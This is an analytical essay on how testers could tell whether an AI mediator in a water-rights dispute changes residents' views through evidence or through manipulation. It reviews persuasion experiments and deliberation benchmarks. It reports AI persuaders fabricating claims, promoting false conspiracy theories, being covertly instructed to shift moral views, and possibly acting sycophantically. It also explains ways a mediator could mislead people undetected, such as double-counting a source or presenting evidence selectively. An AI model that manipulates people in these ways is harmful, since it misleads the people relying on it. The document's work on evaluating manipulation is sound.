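The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a resident initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a shortage is coming, so her odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. During the session she reads a hydrologist's report that predicts one. If such a report is three times as likely when a shortage is coming as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her odds should rise to 0.67 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%. If she tells the tester 80%, her odds are 4, and she has moved too far.

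The excess shift is the gap between reported and warranted belief in log odds, here ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69. She behaved as if she had seen a second piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Log odds are a better unit than percentage points because the same evidence moves people by fewer points when they are nearly certain. For example, it takes about as much evidence to get from 98% to 99% as from 50% to 67%.

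A positive excess doesn't prove manipulation, because the resident may have remembered a dry summer that the tester left out of the calculation. But some causes of an excess are clearly improper. Suppose the mediator's first draft cites "a hydrologist's study" and its second draft cites "recent projections for the reservoir", and both phrases refer to the same report. A resident who takes them for independent sources will multiply her odds by 3 twice. Her odds become 0.67 × 9 = 6, and her belief rises to 86%, although everything she read was true. The excess is ln 3, which is the weight she gave to a second report that doesn't exist.

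An AI mediator could easily make one source sound like several by accident. For example, if five residents mention the same newspaper article, the mediator's summary might say that "several residents pointed to evidence of falling levels."

### Why nobody can simply run it

The first problem is the prior. Testers usually work with group averages, but applying Bayes' theorem to the average prior doesn't generally give the average of the individual posteriors. If half the participants start out 10% confident in a claim and half start out 70% confident, the average is 40%. After evidence for the claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, they should be at 25% and 87.5%, which averages about 56%. A tester who applied the theorem to the 40% average would expect 67% and conclude that the participants had under-reacted, even though each had updated correctly.

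Likelihood ratios are even harder to obtain, because nobody has a record of how often hydrologists predict shortages that never arrive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures, in log odds, how far language models move as they read evidence about scientific hypotheses. After sixteen pieces of evidence, one model had moved about three times as far towards the truth as another. Without likelihood ratios, the larger movement could be a good response to strong evidence or a tendency to overreact to any evidence.

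A panel could instead read the transcripts and rate whether each change in a resident's belief was in proportion to what the resident had just heard. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), 45 annotators did this for conversations in which language models changed their beliefs. The panel might be misled by the same double-counted report, though. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses a language model to break each persuasive message into small pieces of evidence, and updates a network of linked beliefs after every message. This could help a tester find where in a transcript a resident's belief changed more than the evidence warranted, but somebody still has to decide how much each piece should count.

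Most residents can't check a hydrologist's calculations, so it is reasonable for them to give some weight to a source that is usually right. Part of what looks like excess movement may therefore be deserved trust in the mediator. But people may also trust a source that doesn't deserve it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI advisors discussed a series of reasoning questions with participants. In one experiment, the advisor ended by trying to talk each participant out of a correct answer they were very confident about. When participants had seen the right answer after every earlier conversation, advisors with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time and advisors that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. The residents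 won't have that feedback either, because they have to decide about the cap before the ten years are up.

Selective evidence can defeat the test completely. A mediator might have ten relevant facts about the reservoir. Five point towards a shortage, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five point away from one, each with a ratio of ½. Together they cancel out, so a resident who sees all ten should stay at 40%. If the mediator passes on only the first five, she multiplies her odds by 32 and ends up at 96%. She has responded correctly to what she read, so a tester who works from the transcript will find no excess movement. The tester has to calculate the warranted belief from all the evidence the mediator had, including what it left out.

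People's tendency to underreact to evidence also complicates the measurement. In laboratory tasks with bags of coloured chips, where the right answer can be calculated, people generally change their estimates less than they should, which psychologists call conservatism. Suppose residents give evidence half its proper weight in log odds. The hydrologist's report then moves them from 40% to only 54%. If the mediator passes it off as two reports, they reach 67%, which is exactly what one report warrants, so the excess shift is zero even though the mediator has misled them.

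Simulated residents may not provide a reliable baseline, because language models have quirks of their own. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less inclined to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should make no difference.

Finally, many questions in mediation have no correct answer. Two residents may agree entirely about the water and still rate the cap at 20 and 90, because one of them farms. No likelihood ratio can settle how much a farmer's loss should count. A tester can ask residents about the factual beliefs behind their ratings and check those, but can't use this test to judge whether the rest of the shift was warranted. If support for the cap rises by 15 points while beliefs about the reservoir hardly change, something other than evidence about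 the water has moved people. It might be guilt-tripping, or sympathy for the other town, which mediation is supposed to encourage.

### Giving people the evidence without the mediator

People under-react to evidence, so comparing residents with other people who had the same evidence is more useful than comparing them with an ideal reasoner. The evidence-only control provides this comparison, and Google DeepMind's manipulation study used information cards for a similar purpose.

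*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a paper from the German research institute ZEW, comes close to testing this. Three groups of about 280 Americans each encountered arguments about immigration. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one chatted with a human persuader who could earn a dollar for succeeding, and one read a list of ten arguments, five on each side. The chatbot and the human persuaders could draw on the same list. They tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, from whichever side they started.

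People in all three groups moved somewhat closer to the middle, though the change in the group with human persuaders could have been chance. No format did significantly better than another, and those who just read the list moved the most. People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt it dealt best with their own concerns, but this gave the AI no advantage in changing their minds. If a developer found the same for a mediator, it would be decent evidence that the mediator influenced people only through its arguments.

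It would not be conclusive, however. A modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The experiment also had no untreated group, and Walter excluded people who began in the middle, so random changes in people's answers would tend to look like moderation. Even the human persuaders, who were trying to change someone else's mind, moved 0.12 points towards the middle.

All three formats drew on the same ten arguments, but readers saw all ten, whereas the typical AI conversation included only four. If four arguments from a chatbot move people about as much as ten in a text, the chatbot may be more persuasive per argument. An evidence-only control is supposed to reveal that kind of excess, but this comparison would show no difference between the two formats.

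A tighter version would match people individually. For each resident in a mediated session, researchers would list the facts and arguments from the transcript and give only that list to another resident who started with a similar rating. Any difference in how far their ratings moved would then come from something other than the content. That difference still might not be due to manipulation, since a person who can ask questions may understand a fact better than one who only reads it.

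*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in which conversation did seem to matter. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with a political statement, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. This doesn't necessarily contradict Walter's result, because the two comparisons are different. A conversation of several minutes has room for many more facts than a 200-word message, so the extra movement may just reflect the extra content.

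### Removing the facts, or adding more

Another approach is to stop the AI from using facts and measure how much of its influence remains. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, did this during election campaigns in Canada and Poland. AI models argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some models had instructions not to use facts or evidence.

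Among 1,530 participants in Canada, those who talked to opposing AIs ended up 10.0 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. When the AIs did not use facts, the gap was 4.2 points. In Poland, removing facts reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 2.2. Without facts, the AI campaigning for Karol Nawrocki had no detectable overall effect, and it moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards the rival candidate.

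So the effect shrank by between about 60% and 80% when the chatbot couldn't use facts. We can't safely treat that drop as the legitimate share of the influence, or the remainder as the manipulative share. The instruction ruled out reason-based strategies as well as facts, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. The remaining influence could come from appeals to shared values, which are not necessarily manipulative. A chatbot that has to discuss an election without mentioning any facts is also probably odd to talk to, which might make it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to evidence.

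Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the person's moral outlook, or packing the conversation with facts and evidence. Packing in facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

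This is good news for anyone who feared that AI persuades mainly through psychological tricks. It fits the idea that people respond to information, and several of the psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction. But a person who hears twenty good reasons might be responding to the reasons themselves or merely to how many there are. A tester could check by having the mediator present the same report in one sentence to some residents and in six sentences to others. Since the evidence would be the same, any additional movement in the second group would be a response to volume.

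### Arguing for the truth and for a falsehood

If people move because they have weighed the evidence, they should be easier to move towards a true claim than a false one. A tester can check this by giving the same model equally strong instructions to argue each side of a question with a known answer.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued, on a scale from 0 to 100.

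| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but this did seem to make very large changes in belief more common. With the first model, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. GPT-5.2 was also an exception. It mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, so the people it was meant to convince ended up 14 points less convinced.

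Jones and colleagues found a small advantage for the truth on questions about physics, logic and probability. When an AI disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. The gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. A resident who has never thought much about reservoir levels is in the less confident group, and is also the person a mediator can most easily move.

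Suppose a friend says only that an AI has convinced her of something, and the AI was equally likely to be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Given these success rates, her being convinced is hardly any evidence that she is right. It has a likelihood ratio of 81/71, or about 1.14, which should move someone from 50% to 53%. The same calculation gives 66% for the human persuaders in the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, who succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. People may be better at recognizing when a human is wrong than when an AI is, although the difference between humans and AI in that experiment was not statistically significant.

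The AIs in these experiments were trying to persuade, and had permission to make things up. A mediator with neutral instructions might never do either, so the results are better evidence of how well people resist being misled than of how mediators behave. But they undermine any argument from a developer that participants would have noticed if the mediator had misled them.

They also make it risky to ask people how much they learned. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory said they had received more new information than those who heard the case against it (6.2 compared with 5.1 on a ten-point scale). They also rated the arguments as stronger. This may depend on the model, because when all four experiments were pooled, participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued against the theories. Walter also relied on such reports. In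 one of his analyses, people who felt they had learned more moved further towards the middle, while in another they ended up further away from it.

A test of knowledge should use questions with right and wrong answers. Before and after mediation, researchers could ask residents how low the water fell last summer, how much the cap would cost a typical farm, and how many independent studies predict a shortage. The last question would show whether residents had double-counted the report. At least some questions should have answers that count against the side the residents moved towards. If people who now support the cap have learned about the drought but still don't know what the cap would cost, the mediator has probably given them one-sided information.

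### Tasks in which the experimenter holds all the evidence

The host-city trial by Alsobay and colleagues used a hidden-profile task, in which the right choice becomes clear only when members pool their facts. The experimenter writes all the facts and so knows in advance which conclusion they warrant. Each city had ten facts, with good ones scored +1, neutral ones 0 and bad ones −1. On the full set, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up scored 2. On the facts any one member could see, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

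The researchers also recorded which facts came up in each discussion, so they could compare the city each group chose with the one it should have chosen given what its members had said.

| Help the group received | The facts mentioned favoured the best city | The group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| A single reminder to share facts | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
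| AI facilitator | 63% | 23% |

Groups of every kind moved far less than their own evidence warranted. They had all started with the runner-up as their favourite, and points for or against it counted nearly twice as much in their decisions as points about the best city. This is another case of under-reaction, in a setting where the experimenter can measure it. The shortfall was largest with the AI facilitator, at 40 percentage points compared with 17 for the human one, but with only about 70 groups of each kind, the difference may be due to chance.

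The AI wasn't trying to favour any city, so the trial provides little evidence about manipulation. A small change could make it one of the better tests available. Researchers could secretly instruct the facilitator to promote the runner-up in half the groups. If the facilitator steered the conversation away from the best city's strengths, the values in the first column of the table would fall. If it let the facts come out but got people to misjudge them, the gap between the columns would grow. Few other designs can separate these two kinds of steering.

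The scoring gives every fact equal weight, so a group that cares a lot about humidity could reasonably choose a city with a lower score. Participants also have no loyalty to a fictional city, so they might resist a slanted facilitator more or less than residents of a real city would.

### Does working through facts make persuasion legitimate?

A developer with results like those of Lin and colleagues may well be right that the mediator's influence mostly vanishes when the facts are taken out. But this doesn't show that the mediator persuades people by giving them reasons, because an AI can mislead people with facts, or with things that look like facts.

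Some of the facts may be false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the AIs' claims were accurate overall, but accuracy tended to drop as persuasiveness rose. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to pack in information, and 78% when using other strategies. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that this doesn't mean falsehoods persuade better than truths. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy most likely drops because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

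Accurate facts can be one-sided. In one of their experiments, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the amount by which it raised belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because in some conversations the model stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. The instruction made little difference to how far the model lowered belief when told to argue against a theory, which was 11.0 points. It is encouraging that a single instruction reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories so much, but the model could still move people towards theories that were nearly all false by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, in which a line-by-line fact-check would have found few problems, raised belief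 by 11.5 points.

An AI can also make more factual claims than anyone can check. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them (roughly seven) inaccurate. At their experiments' average conversation length of nine minutes, a participant would face a new claim every 24 seconds. Legitimate persuasion gives people reasons they can assess for themselves. Nobody can assess reasons at that rate, so the rate would be a problem even if every claim were true.

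This is easier to check for an AI mediator than for an AI campaigner, because most of a mediator's facts should come from the participants. A tester can list everything the residents wrote, along with any documents the mediator had, and check its drafts for facts it used, dropped, repeated as though they were new, or added itself. If the mediator included both towns' main evidence, counted each source once and added little that nobody had raised, that would support the developer's claim of legitimate persuasion much better than the finding that the mediator is less persuasive without facts.

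## Does the change resemble what balanced deliberation produces?

Because evidence alone can't settle a dispute over values, a tester needs another standard. The tester could find a process that nearly everybody accepts as fair, see how it changes people's views, and check whether the mediator changes them similarly. People who disagree bitterly about the cap may still agree on what a fair discussion of it would look like.

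### How a deliberative poll works

One such process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, put the number held so far at more than 150, in 50 countries. A poll on the reservoir would go roughly like this:

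1. The organisers draw a random sample of residents from both towns and pay them to attend, so that people with little interest in water policy come too.
2. Each participant privately rates a set of proposals, for example from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour).
3. Everyone reads briefing materials that set out the facts and the main arguments on each side.
4. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups, which discuss the proposals with a moderator who intervenes only lightly.
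5. Between discussions, the groups put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Each participant privately rates the same proposals again.

Nobody asks the participants to reach agreement or make a joint decision, and the organisers discourage shows of hands. If average support for the cap rose in such a poll, the natural explanation would be that people had learned something or heard a good argument. The whole comparison with AI depends on that assumption.

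### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for AI influence. The polls had 2,460 participants in total and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. The paper used 65 proposals from these polls, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month and building a new generation of nuclear plants.

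They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each at random to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The rest, the control group, chatted with a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

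For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to an AI with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the questions on US policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). It also held within groups of people who shared a party or a starting opinion. There was no significant association in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

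Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the match came from talking about the topic, not just from using a chatbot. They are probably right, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The control group was only a third the size of the other group, so its averages were noisier, and finding a significant result in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

The six models shifted participants' views in much the same way, but participants rated them quite differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most measures. An organiser choosing a mediator is therefore unlikely to learn much about its influence from satisfaction scores. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

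### Where the AI and the polls parted ways

People's opinions moved closer together in the polls. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, fell by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, whereas it rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not measurably change after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

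The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear in a way that a stranger from the other party would not. A simpler possible explanation is that people alone with a chatbot don't meet their opponents, as people in a poll do. The polls also took much longer than ten minutes. The AI may not have caused the increase in spread, since the difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

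This is the study's most important result for mediators, because bringing people closer together is a large part of their job. One-to-one conversations moved average opinion in the same direction as polls do, but didn't reproduce the polls' effect on disagreement. We can't infer that a mediator would also fail to reduce disagreement, since a mediator does pass on what the other side thinks. We also can't assume that a mediator would move average opinion in the same direction as polls do.

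### What would a match show?

A mediator can shift opinion in the same direction as balanced deliberation and still manipulate people. Suppose support for the cap rises in a deliberative poll, and also rises after mediation because the mediator falsely told residents that most of their neighbours had come to support it. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, so they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

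A high correlation can also hide a tendency to raise support for every proposal. Suppose a poll changes support for five reservoir proposals by +10, +5, 0, −5 and −10 points, and a mediator changes it by +14, +12, +10, +8 and +6. The correlation is perfect, but the mediator has raised support for all five proposals, including the two that the poll made less popular. A mediator that tends to persuade people to support any proposal they discuss would produce figures like these. Testers should therefore compare the sizes and signs of the changes as well as their correlation.

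A mismatch is more informative, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing. Hewitt and colleagues list four limits of their standard, and each could make an honest AI look bad or a slanted one look good:

- Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is perfectly neutral.
- The polls age. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years.
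- The participants were all American, and the idea that this kind of discussion is the fair way to change minds comes from Western liberal democracy.
- An AI might do better than the poll, for instance by supplying an important fact that the briefing materials lacked. Marking it down for the difference would then be perverse.

For these reasons, *DeliberationBench* argues against training models towards a correlation of one. It treats a correlation near or below zero as a reason to investigate, especially when the difference would benefit the company that makes the model. For example, its proposals include whether chatbots should use people's past conversations or other online activity to personalise answers. If support for this rose after people talked to a chatbot but fell in a deliberative poll, I doubt anyone would attribute the rise to better information.

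### Is the standard itself free of undue influence?

People in a discussion want to be liked, and some are more confident or better educated than others. A deliberative poll could therefore change minds for bad reasons even without an AI mediator. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for three such effects in 21 polls. Their 2,601 cases each paired one small group with one issue, and they put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

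| Feared effect | What it would look like | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' opinions become less spread out | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | The average moves towards the initial views of the men, the better educated or the better off | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

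Polarisation and domination happened slightly less often than their opposites, and homogenisation was slight. All three should have been common and large if social pressure had driven the changes. In a group of twenty, two people each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle can produce more homogenisation than the average observed. A lack of movement can't explain these results, since the average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale.

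This is fairly good evidence that confident participants don't routinely overpower meek ones in the polls. Fishkin is one of the paper's four authors, so the assessment isn't independent, but the data set is large and the measures are clearly defined. The bigger problem is that these measures would miss some kinds of distortion. A slanted briefing document would push groups towards the nearer extreme on some issues and away from it on others, and the two effects could cancel out in the averages. Influence from a persuasive participant who wasn't rich, male or well educated wouldn't show up as domination. Luskin and colleagues ultimately want deliberation to bring out the opinions people would hold after unlimited thought, which nobody can observe.

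Luskin and colleagues found an average homogenisation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, the same as the fall in spread in the polls behind DeliberationBench. The measurements differ somewhat, because Luskin and colleagues looked within small groups, but it is much the same kind of change. They treat it as a possible distortion that turned out to be faint, while DeliberationBench treats the AI's failure to produce it as a divergence worth investigating. So whether a mediator narrows the spread of opinion doesn't by itself show whether it has done anything right or wrong.

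### Applying the benchmark to a mediator

The most direct way to adapt the benchmark is to put the mediator inside a deliberative poll. The organisers would randomly assign an AI mediator to half of the small groups and the usual human moderator to the other half. All the groups would read the same briefing materials and question the same experts in the same week. This avoids the problems of ageing polls and differences between samples, and participants in both halves meet people who disagree with them. The tester would compare the average change, the spread within groups and the gap between the two towns, counting each group as one unit for the reasons given earlier.

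The mediator's task is harder to match between AI-led and human-led groups. Luskin and colleagues argue that asking a group for consensus or a joint decision encourages homogenisation and may give social pressure more influence. AI mediators usually ask for something similar, since they draft statements for the whole group to endorse. If opinions converged more in the AI-led groups, the cause might be the drafting rather than the AI. To separate the two, the human moderators would have to draft joint statements as well.

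Mediation also tends to concern one or two questions, whereas DeliberationBench had 65. A mediator that pushed people in a random direction would match the poll's direction on a single question half the time. With six unrelated proposals, it would match on all six only once in 64 attempts, but proposals about the same reservoir are usually related. A developer therefore needs results from many disputes to support a general claim.

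All this is expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to simulate users for each new model and run an experiment with people only when the simulation shows something unusual. That may work for one-to-one chats, but it looks less promising for groups. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,320 discussions among groups of five language models on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models were about as respectful and well reasoned as people, by an automated measure. But they began with about a third of the human assemblies' diversity of opinion, and their views moved slightly further apart during discussion, while the humans' views moved closer together. Giving the models personas based on real participants made them more diverse than the humans, but in a small pilot they still did not change their minds the way people do.

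### The Deliberative Reason Index

Average ratings can't show whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is an attempt to measure this fit within a group, and it builds on *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007). The idea is that people who have deliberated well may still disagree about what to do, but they should share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them.

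Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a handful of policy options. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates two rank correlations, one for the statements (ρ_C) and one for the options (ρ_P). Each runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If the pair's conclusions fit their reasons, the two correlations should be about equal. The pair's inconsistency is d = |ρ_C − ρ_P| / √2, which is its distance from the line of equality on a graph. Niemeyer and Veri, in *Deliberative Reason Index*, then define the score of person i as

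DRI_i = (−2D̄_i + λ) / λ

where D̄_i is the average of d over all the pairs that include that person, and λ is the largest average distance they allow for, about 0.71 (√2/2). The group's DRI is the average of its members' scores. For two people the formula reduces to 1 − 2 × |ρ_C − ρ_P|.

Suppose Ana and Ben, from different towns, put the statements about the reservoir in nearly the same order, so that ρ_C = 0.9. They rank four options as follows.

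| Option | Ana | Ben before mediation | Ben after mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on withdrawals | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Drought fund | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Voluntary limits | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No change | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before mediation, Ana and Ben care about the same things but want different policies, so ρ_P is 0.2 and their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. Afterwards, ρ_P is 0.8 and their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Two people can also score high without agreeing. If both correlations had been −0.5, Ana and Ben would have scored a perfect 1, because they would have disagreed as much about the policies as about the reasons.

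Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, found that the DRI rose in 16 of 19 deliberative forums. In one Swedish study with a control group, it rose substantially among those who deliberated but not among those who only filled in the surveys. The most dramatic case was a citizens' jury of 12 people on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Beforehand, the jurors largely agreed about protecting the rainforest and the reef, but misleading campaigns had split them over what to do with the road, and their DRI was about zero. After deliberation it was 0.49, and a strong majority favoured closing the road, although their views on the considerations had changed rather little.

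### Can the index detect manipulated preferences?

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it largely can. If people just went along with the group, they would agree more about the options without agreeing more about the considerations, and the index would fall. This argument holds only for people who start out about as far apart on the options as on the considerations. Ana and Ben agreed far more about the considerations than about the options, which Niemeyer and Veri describe as the usual pattern before deliberation. From there, anything that moves Ben's ranking closer to Ana's will raise the index, whether a good argument or a false report that his neighbours support the cap.

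Niemeyer and colleagues reply that people fill in the surveys privately and so gain nothing by conforming. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about peer pressure, but it doesn't help if Ben believes what the mediator told him. They also point out that pairs who kept disagreeing about both the considerations and the options became more consistent too. This is a better reply, since pushing everyone towards one option wouldn't have that effect. A tester could look at those pairs separately.

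They also concede that the index could rise if participants unconsciously adopted a framework supplied by experts. They think this is unlikely when people hear from several sides, and found no sign of it in their forums. But participants in an AI-mediated session may all read the same AI-written summary. If that summary presents the dispute as a matter of drought risk and barely mentions farm incomes, residents may come to share its way of connecting reasons to policies, which would raise the index.

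A fall in the index is more suspicious. Two residents might begin with correlations of 0.1 on both the considerations and the options, and end with 0.1 and 0.8. Their DRI drops from 1 to −0.4 because they now agree more on policies without agreeing more on the reasons for them. The mediator may have talked up one option. But one resident may now back the cap to protect the fish and the other because a fixed limit makes it easier to plan the planting, which would be a good outcome of mediation.

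The two correlations are therefore more useful to look at than the index alone. Flechtner reports that in human assemblies on the persona pilot's topics, agreement rose by 0.104 on the options and by 0.077 on the considerations, so a somewhat larger rise on the options is normal. If the difference were much larger in mediated groups than in unmediated ones, the transcripts would be worth reading. Flechtner proposes this type of evaluation for the Habermas Machine, whose groups converged after mediation. It would help distinguish people who have taken in one another's reasons from people who have only been offered wording they can all accept.

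The survey needs as much care as the formula. Niemeyer and Veri warn that vague statements can inflate the score and that leaving out an important consideration can distort it. If a tester wrote the statements from the mediator's own summary, the survey would also omit anything the mediator had suppressed. The statements should come from what residents and local campaigners were saying before the mediator got involved. A group of five has only ten pairs, so a high score may be luck. The *deliberr* software (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) includes a permutation test that estimates how often a score at least as high would arise by chance. It also offers both the original formula and an adjusted version, so anyone who publishes a DRI should state which one they used.

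## Does the change last, and what would that show?

A developer might respond to doubts about its mediator by asking the residents to rate the cap again a month later, expecting views based on reasons they understand to outlast views produced by momentary pressure. A resident who came round to the cap because of the hydrologist's report can still think about the report after the session. If she came round because the mediator kept hinting that she was the last holdout, the pressure stops when she logs off, and her old opinion should return. Earlier research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that attitudes people change without much thought tend to be less persistent.

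### Good changes can fade and bad ones can last

The argument can fail in both directions. A resident may forget how low the water fell last summer, and the cap may then look like a needless expense again. Or she may hear a good argument against the cap from a neighbour. Either way, her support fades although the mediator did nothing wrong.

Manipulation can also have lasting effects. Suppose the mediator falsely tells a resident that nearly everyone supports the cap, and she then defends it at a public meeting. Backing down would be embarrassing, and she may have convinced herself while speaking. The choice-blindness experiments in the next section show people defending answers they never gave. AI mediators usually finish by asking people to endorse a statement, which could entrench a manipulated view in the same way. Repetition could also make the shift last, for example if the council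 prints the mediator's slanted summary on posters and residents keep seeing it.

A false claim can also support an opinion for as long as a true one if nobody corrects it. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

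*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a small real-world example. The researchers asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. Without telling the participants, they had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency on acts rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

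A chatbot that always argues against whatever view the person currently holds comes close to Klenk's description of a manipulator. The evidence is not very strong, though. Extreme first answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which is where the chatbot was pushing people. Teng and colleagues report ruling this out, but their sample was small.

A more welcome change lasted just as well over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility by 0.19 points relative to a control group (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.27). The difference was still 0.19 points 14 days later. Two weeks may therefore be too short a follow-up to show much about how a change came about.

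### What follow-ups have found

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions straight after the conversation, and follow-ups are rare, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The best-known follow-up is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans who believed a conspiracy theory spent about eight minutes discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, their belief fell 16.8 points more (13.8 to 19.7) on a scale from 0 to 100 than it did in a control group that discussed something else.

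The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months. Belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation; the estimated difference at two months was 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of these dropouts had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9).

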